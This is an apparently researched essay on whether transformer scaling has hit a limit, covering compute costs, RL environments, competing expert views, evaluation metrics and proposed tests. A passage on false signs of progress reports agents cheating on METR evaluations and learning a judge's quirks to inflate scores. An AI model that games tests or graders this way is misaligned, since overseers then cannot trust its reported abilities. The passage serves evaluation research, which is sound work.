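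They also suggest why pretraining had seemed to slow. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. On this account, the apparent slowdown came from a company's difficulties, not from a law of diminishing returns. Outsiders can't confirm this. Also, because the test uses only code, a larger share of code in the training data could explain some of the drop.

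### Who will pay for more compute?

Chips are getting cheaper, but not fast enough to offset the growth in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the cost of the largest training runs will rise about 3.4-fold a year (5/1.49). At that rate, a company that spends $1 billion on a run today would spend about $38 billion on one three years later.

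Nobody can sustain that for long unless revenue grows at a similar rate. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the AI100 panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel found that AI's economic effects did not yet appear in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. It also reported growing opposition to data centres in the United States, where voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures the week before the report came out.

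With a constant budget and no other improvements, compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. A tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of about 17 months. The scaling curve would be unchanged, but agents would move along it at a quarter of the speed, so a graph of their scores over time would look as if scaling had reached a limit.

A better architecture could help here by reaching the same loss with less compute. A network that needed a third as much would be a valuable discovery, but at current growth rates it would only delay the problem of cost by about eight months.

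### Too few tasks with quick answers

Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can check the result, so developers build practice environments, often called gyms, that automatically score a model's attempts at tasks such as coding or proving theorems. *Transformer* credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but notes that models still struggle in open-ended situations where it is unclear which action deserves the reward.

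Slow feedback limits learning even when the eventual score is reliable. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 rounds of feedback, each based on what it learned in the one before. If each round takes a minute, the agent will finish in about 17 hours. If each takes a week, as a modest laboratory experiment might, it will need about 19 years. Running many experiments at the same time produces more data per round, but the rounds still have to happen one after another.

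Developers can partly avoid the wait by building simulations, like the one used to train the search agent in *DR Tulu 2*. This works for document search because a copy of the collection behaves much like the original. But a simulation of a drug trial or a product launch would have to predict the result that the agent is supposed to discover. Language models can also act as judges, but an agent trained on a poor judge's ratings will learn the judge's mistakes.

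David Silver's plan depends even more heavily on feedback. Silver, who led RL research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to build superintelligence without imitating human data. AlphaZero learned chess this way, but chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play a game in seconds. Few jobs have all of these properties. Silver's method would avoid the shortage of human text but worsen the shortage of good environments.

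### What the sceptics and the optimists expect

Most of the sceptics accept that scaling works and disagree about what it leaves out. The table compares their explanations.

| Who | What they think is missing | What they propose |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | A model of cause and effect | World models that predict abstract summaries |
| Silver | Learning from its own experience instead of human data | RL on a much larger scale |
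| Cao | Concepts that can change after training | Language models combined with symbolic reasoning |
| Ilya Sutskever | New research ideas | Research "again, just with big computers" |
| AI100 panel | New high-quality data and affordable compute | Better algorithms, smaller models, more time to reason |

Only Cao's explanation is mainly about the network's structure. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that an age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research has now begun. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the models generalise much worse than people do.

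Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, is a more surprising critic, because supporters of scaling often cite his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In it, Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. In another 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that language models don't follow this advice, because they depend on imitating people. In his view, they learn what a person would say, but have no goal in the world that would show whether it was right. RL on checkable tasks partly answers this objection, since a program either passes its tests or doesn't, but it doesn't meet Sutton's demand that an agent keep learning throughout its life.

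Pachocki is the clearest defender of scaling, and sees advanced AI mostly as a way to use what a network learns by compressing a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which at the 2026 rate of improvement is about half a year beyond the model at 0.76. Pachocki also thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027. That forecast relies on new methods as well as scale, so it is closer to Sutskever's "age of research" than it would seem from the slogans.

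Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. OpenAI is hedging too, and recently hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

Funding is weak evidence about who is right. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, which shows that investors think the alternatives have some chance of a very large return. An investor could reasonably make that bet while expecting transformers to stay ahead.

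### The same progress measured in two ways

People can also agree about the models but disagree about whether returns are diminishing. Fogelson and colleagues show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (July 2026) that the answer depends on the metric. To illustrate with METR's curve, suppose each model costs ten times as much as the last and has a 50% horizon four times as long, and that the curve's steepness, β, is 1.

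| Cost | 50% horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Added hours | Added points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 50% | – | – |
| 10 | 4 hours | 80% | 3 | 30 |
| 100 | 16 hours | 94% | 12 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 64 hours | 98% | 48 | 4 |

The last model adds the most hours and the fewest percentage points. Progress would seem to nearly stop for someone who needs one-hour tasks done, but speed up for someone with a two-week project. Both would be right, since the two columns describe the same models. Someone who cares about hours gained per dollar would see diminishing returns throughout, because costs rise faster than the horizon.

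OpenAI's loss figures have led to a dispute of this kind. The loss began falling much faster in 2026, but two broad indices of ability showed no matching break in their trends. METR has suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The loss measures how well a model predicts text without first reasoning about it, so a model could become much better at that but gain less than its predecessors from thinking for longer. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

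### What produced the recent gains?

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 gives an idea of how much progress came from outside pretraining. The two OpenAI models had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, so the difference came largely from RL and the longer reasoning that RL taught the model. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reported that large-scale RL followed the same trend as pretraining, with more compute producing better performance.

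For this reason, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, warns against judging models by loss alone. Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026. The curve also falls over time, but it doesn't reflect anything a model learns through RL.

The arrival of RL may explain an acceleration that others attribute to AI helping with research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Anthropic's models did the same only in late 2025. If AI research assistants caused the second change, something else must have caused the first, because agents in 2024 were not good enough to speed up research that much. A simpler explanation is that both companies got a single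 boost from large-scale RL, and Anthropic got it later. But the data are noisy, and two similar-looking changes can have different causes.

In 2026 pretraining seems to have become important again, at least at OpenAI. The newest models therefore combine better pretraining with more RL, longer reasoning and better harnesses, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Major developers also disclose less about training data and model size than they used to, according to Fudan University's commentary on the 2026 AI Index Report. The average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

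Because of this secrecy, critics may blame the transformer if the next model disappoints, when the cause was a shortage of training environments or a failed training run. If the model does very well, supporters may credit transformers and scale even though the company had replaced most of its attention layers with something else.

### What "transformer plus scale" can still mean

Transformer scaling, in the narrow sense, means training a transformer to predict text with ever more parameters and data. The leading companies stopped relying on that alone when they introduced reasoning models in 2024. Nobody is building frontier agents that way now, so current agents can't be used to judge whether it would have been enough.

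In a broader sense, transformer scaling means that developers keep a network made largely of attention layers, train it by small adjustments to its weights, and get most of their improvement from more compute in pretraining, RL and inference. This describes current practice much better than the narrower sense does. It allows for tools, files and programs, which an agent needs for long tasks, and for hybrids that keep some full attention. It excludes the systems Cao wants, which rewrite their own concepts, and the agents Sutton wants, which never stop learning.

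The boundary is still unclear. A future agent might use Kimi Linear's mix of layers, learn mostly from RL as Silver hopes, and update its weights every night. Its developers could call it the latest stage of scaling, while LeCun and Sutton could each say it had moved toward his view.

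## What evidence would show that scaling transformers has reached a limit?

People will argue less about whether a future system still counts as a scaled transformer if they agree beforehand on what would show a limit. Results from the early part of a curve can't show a limit, because curves with different ceilings can be nearly identical there. This happens, for example, when two agents' success rates follow log-sigmoids with b = 1, one with a ceiling of 1.0 and a midpoint of 1, and the other with a ceiling of 0.6 and a midpoint of 0.56.

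| Resource t | Score with ceiling 1.0 | Score with ceiling 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

When t is far below the midpoint, the formula with b = 1 reduces to S ≈ (Smax/tmid)·t, so early data determine only the ratio of the ceiling (Smax) to the midpoint (tmid). This ratio is 1 for the first agent and 1.07 for the second, so their early scores are nearly equal. An evaluator would need about 100,000 attempts at t = 0.01 to separate the two scores by two standard errors, compared with about 75 at t = 1.

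Epidemiologists face the same problem when they forecast outbreaks. In *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK*, ten days of case reports were not enough to distinguish exponential growth from slower growth. Twenty days were enough, although the epidemic did not peak until day 43. Estimates of the final size take longer to settle. In *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, which covers the Zika outbreaks in Brazil, they settled only once the data ran slightly past the turning point. Researchers may likewise see agents' progress slow well before they can tell where it will stop.

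A good fit doesn't identify the cause of a curve. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied two formulas to models' results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. In one, success falls exponentially with the time a person needs to solve a problem. The other is METR's logistic curve. Both formulas ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar time horizons.

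A real slowdown would take time to detect. If the horizon's doubling time rose from 3.6 months to seven, the new trend would take about nine months to fall below the old one by a factor of 2.3. The lower end of METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is below its central estimate by the same factor, so a smaller gap could be measurement error. Measuring several models on the same tasks would reveal the change sooner.

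### False signs of a limit

A score can level off because the evaluation stops agents too early. McFadyen and colleagues list tight token budgets, caps on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of context as possible causes. Evaluators sometimes set a low budget on purpose. According to METR's review of ways to measure agents, the UK AI Security Institute capped tokens at 2.5 million in one analysis because models otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate their time horizons. To check whether limits are holding a score down, evaluators can count how many attempts ended at a limit, then raise the limit and see whether the score changes.

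Faulty tasks also produce a plateau. If the answer key is wrong, strong models from different developers will tend to fail the same items, so experts should re-examine the items that every strong model fails. When the tasks are sound but too easy, the only remedy is to write harder ones, and the need can become urgent quickly. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) already described the larger version as nearly saturated.

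When success rates on a test are near 100%, METR's review suggests counting the "nines" of reliability, −log10(1 − p), where p is the success rate. A rate of 90% gives 1, 99% gives 2 and 99.9% gives 3, so large cuts in the failure rate remain visible. But this scale doesn't correct for errors in the test. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, an agent that is always right will score only 1.3.

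A poor harness can hide a model's ability. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra's apparent limit disappeared once the model could keep its earlier reasoning. Evaluators can check for this problem by running the same model in several harnesses, including one that its developer recommends. Using one harness for every model makes the comparison fairer, but McFadyen and colleagues warn that it may still understate what the models can do.

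Finally, a model may lack a skill because its training never rewarded it. Researchers can check this by rewarding the skill, then testing the model on kinds of problem that the training left out. For example, the small model that Kriz and colleagues trained on animals also got better at identifying countries. Failure after long and varied training would be much stronger evidence of a limit than failure by a model that had never practised the skill.

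### False signs of continued scaling

Cheating by agents can also make progress look better than it is. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases. METR now uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. When it is unclear how to score a run, evaluators can publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A trend is more convincing if it holds under every rule.

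An agent can learn a judge's quirks without obviously cheating. *EdgeBench* also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. But these scores come from the same judge that gives the agent feedback, so they could rise as the agent learns what that judge rewards. A second set of hidden tests, used only after the run ends, would help show how much of the improvement was real.

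Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test or its answers. Evaluators can check for it by writing new, private tasks of the same difficulty. If people find the old and new tasks equally hard but a model scores 80% on the old ones and 60% on the new, much of the 20-point gap may come from memorization.

A developer can also buy a higher score with spending that it doesn't report. METR's review describes a measure called cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. Suppose an old agent costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while a new one costs $30 and succeeds 60% of the time. The new agent scores 20 percentage points higher, but each success costs $50 instead of $5. The new agent may still be useful, since it may solve tasks that the old one never could, but anyone claiming progress should also compare the agents at equal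 spending. That spending should include the cost of experiments, which made up most of the bill in METR's speedrun.

Even a measure designed in good faith can rise faster than the ability it is meant to track. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warns that METR's time horizon could go to infinity while other measures of intelligence do not. This might happen if, as in Cotra's example, an agent learns to divide long projects into short ones. Claims of continued scaling are therefore safer when several measures with different units all rise.

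### Tests that could tell the difference

The most useful test is to predict the result of a large training run from small ones, publish the prediction and count how often such predictions fail. Zheng and colleagues criticise the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws for language models because neither study checked its fitted laws at larger scales. Researchers at DeepSeek made such a check in 2024.

A forecast can also help decide which of two curves is right. Suppose researchers have fitted both curves in the opening example and then test the agent on 20 new tasks at t = 10. The curve with the higher ceiling predicts a success rate of 91%, and the other predicts 57%. If the agent solves 18 of the 20 tasks, that result is about 200 times as likely under the first curve as under the second.

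The direction of forecast errors matters as well as their size. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, results at 10 times the compute fell short of the forecast in one game and exceeded it in the other, but at 100 times they fell short in both. If errors were equally likely in either direction, results would fall short in both of two games by chance a quarter of the time, but in all of ten games only about once in a thousand. Researchers would also need to search again for good training settings at the largest scale, so that they didn't mistake poor settings for a limit.

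Another test is to give several generations of models ten times the inference budget under the same protocol. An early FrontierMath harness allowed 100,000 tokens, a later standard allowed 1 million, and McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million. A new model that is only more efficient will match its predecessor's scores with fewer tokens but level off at the same maximum, while one that can solve more problems will level off at a higher score.

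McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models began to succeed at lower budgets. They also found signs that, on every benchmark except HealthBench, these models improved faster after that point. By contrast, if transformer scaling had reached a limit, several generations in a row would level off at the same score, even with ten times the budget, on tasks where people could still do better.

Comparing agents with human experts shows whether a task still has room for improvement. If both stop improving, the task may be exhausted, but if experts keep improving after agents stop, the limit lies with the agents. METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people overtake agents, offers a way to track this. A horizon that stayed the same over several generations of agents would be a warning sign. According to METR's review, agents and people should both know their budget in advance.

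Researchers also need to test agents on tasks with slow or unclear feedback, since progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to them. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review called this the central question about METR's November results. OpenAI has found a similar weakness on work that requires judgement, according to Faisal. Weaker performance on these tasks wouldn't by itself reveal the cause. To find it, researchers could take one such task, pay experts to give the agent prompt and detailed feedback during training, and then test it on new cases without that help. If the agent improved, a lack of feedback had been holding it back.

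To attribute a plateau to the transformer, researchers would have to train another architecture with the same compute, data and feedback. Kaplan and colleagues made a small comparison of this kind with the LSTM. A new network that needed a third of the compute to reach any given loss would have the same advantage at every scale, and the two curves would be parallel on logarithmic axes if the loss followed a simple power law. The transformer has reached a limit only if its performance levels off while the other network keeps improving.

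Experiments over a narrow range of compute could fail to distinguish a network with a better exponent from one that needs a fixed fraction of the transformer's compute. With the 2020 exponent of 0.05, a network that needs a third of the compute has a 5% lower loss at equal compute. A network that started level with the transformer but had an exponent of 0.06 would also have a loss about 5% lower after a hundredfold increase in compute. After a millionfold increase, its loss would be 13% lower and the gap would still be growing. Small experiments might miss the better network altogether, because some algorithms may help only at large scale. Davidson (2026) raises this possibility in *Updates from METR report*.

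OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet that another architecture will bring as big a gain over transformers as transformers brought over LSTMs, according to *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. Even if he is right, a better architecture wouldn't prove that transformers had stopped improving. They might only be too expensive by comparison to be worth scaling.

### What each explanation predicts

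The next table compares what researchers should see if scaling continues, if a shortage of data, money or feedback limits it, and if the architecture limits it.

| Test | Scaling continues | Inputs are the constraint | The architecture is the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast large runs from small ones | Misses are small and go both ways | Runs with enough data and feedback match the forecast | Shortfalls grow even with enough data and feedback |
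| Extend inference budgets tenfold | Newer models reach higher scores | Ceilings rise when developers add training data or tasks | Generations level off at the same score whatever developers add |
| Compare returns to effort with people's | People overtake agents at ever larger budgets | That budget grows only where developers add inputs | That budget stops growing whatever developers add |
| Use tasks with slow or unclear feedback | Agents improve, perhaps after a delay | Agents improve once they train with good feedback | Agents stay poor even after such training |
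| Train another architecture on the same inputs | It does about as well, or is better by a constant factor | It levels off in the same place | It keeps improving where the transformer stops |

Only the last test can distinguish a limit of the architecture from a limit of the learning method. If transformers and every other network failed the first four tests, the problem might lie in next-token prediction or RL rather than the architecture. Different explanations can also hold for different tasks at the same time. For example, coding agents might keep improving while agents that design drugs wait for laboratory results.

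METR's study of Anthropic offers some evidence on whether a shortage of inputs already tightly limits AI progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Davidson takes this as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI labour from speeding up research at all. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, and METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

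### Predictions already on record

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that growth had begun to slow in June 2025. METR's own analysis had found no such turning point. The two fits weigh errors differently. METR uses the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same percentage error counts equally for old and new models. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, which gives the latest models far more influence on the fit.

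The paper's S-curve failed almost at once. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point, and GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably no more than about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon it now estimates at about 12 hours. The GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 estimates come from different versions of METR's suite, but the change of suite raised GPT-5's horizon by only 55%, which is too little to explain the difference.

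Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which an AI system's horizon depends on its base ability multiplied by a reasoning factor, and each follows its own S-curve. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential until the last one flattens. In their fit, base ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026, then levels off.

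That plateau has not appeared when predicted. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about seven hours in July 2026. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, the formula implies that the horizon could at most roughly double afterwards, to about 14 hours. By September, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks about a working week long. That is nearly three times the 14-hour limit, though the change of task suite makes the comparison inexact.

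The idea behind the forecast could still be right, because Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no new breakthrough arrived, and OpenAI's faster pretraining progress in 2026 could count as one. To test the idea fairly, its supporters would need to define a breakthrough before seeing the next results. Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative and accept that data alone can't rule out either curve.

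Forecasting sites host more direct questions about the architecture. One on Metaculus, from 2024, is whether transformers will still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. The forecast probability that they will was 90% in February 2025 and 98% that October, with 19 forecasters. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a play-money market based on a wager between the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush on almost the same proposition, with the same date. In April 2026, the market gave "Transformer-like" models only a 64% chance.

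Part of the uncertainty may be about what counts as a transformer, since several recent models combine attention with other kinds of layer. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* addresses this by listing the parts a model must have, including multi-head self-attention, and the changes to them that are allowed. It stood at 63% in September 2025. Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* also covers image models, time-series forecasting and what companies use in their products. It stood at 16% in February 2026, but only five people had traded.

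None of these questions tests for a limit. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, a result too close to call counts as a win for transformers. One trader there bet on them because companies seemed unlikely to pay for a large training run on a new design. In the Frankle–Rush market, another stopped betting against them after concluding that researchers would concentrate on RL instead of architecture. Transformers could therefore stay in the lead after they had stopped improving, because nobody had paid to scale up a rival, or lose the lead while still improving steadily. A more informative question would be whether the best transformer will score at least as high as a curve fitted today predicts, on a private set of tasks with a specified budget and date.
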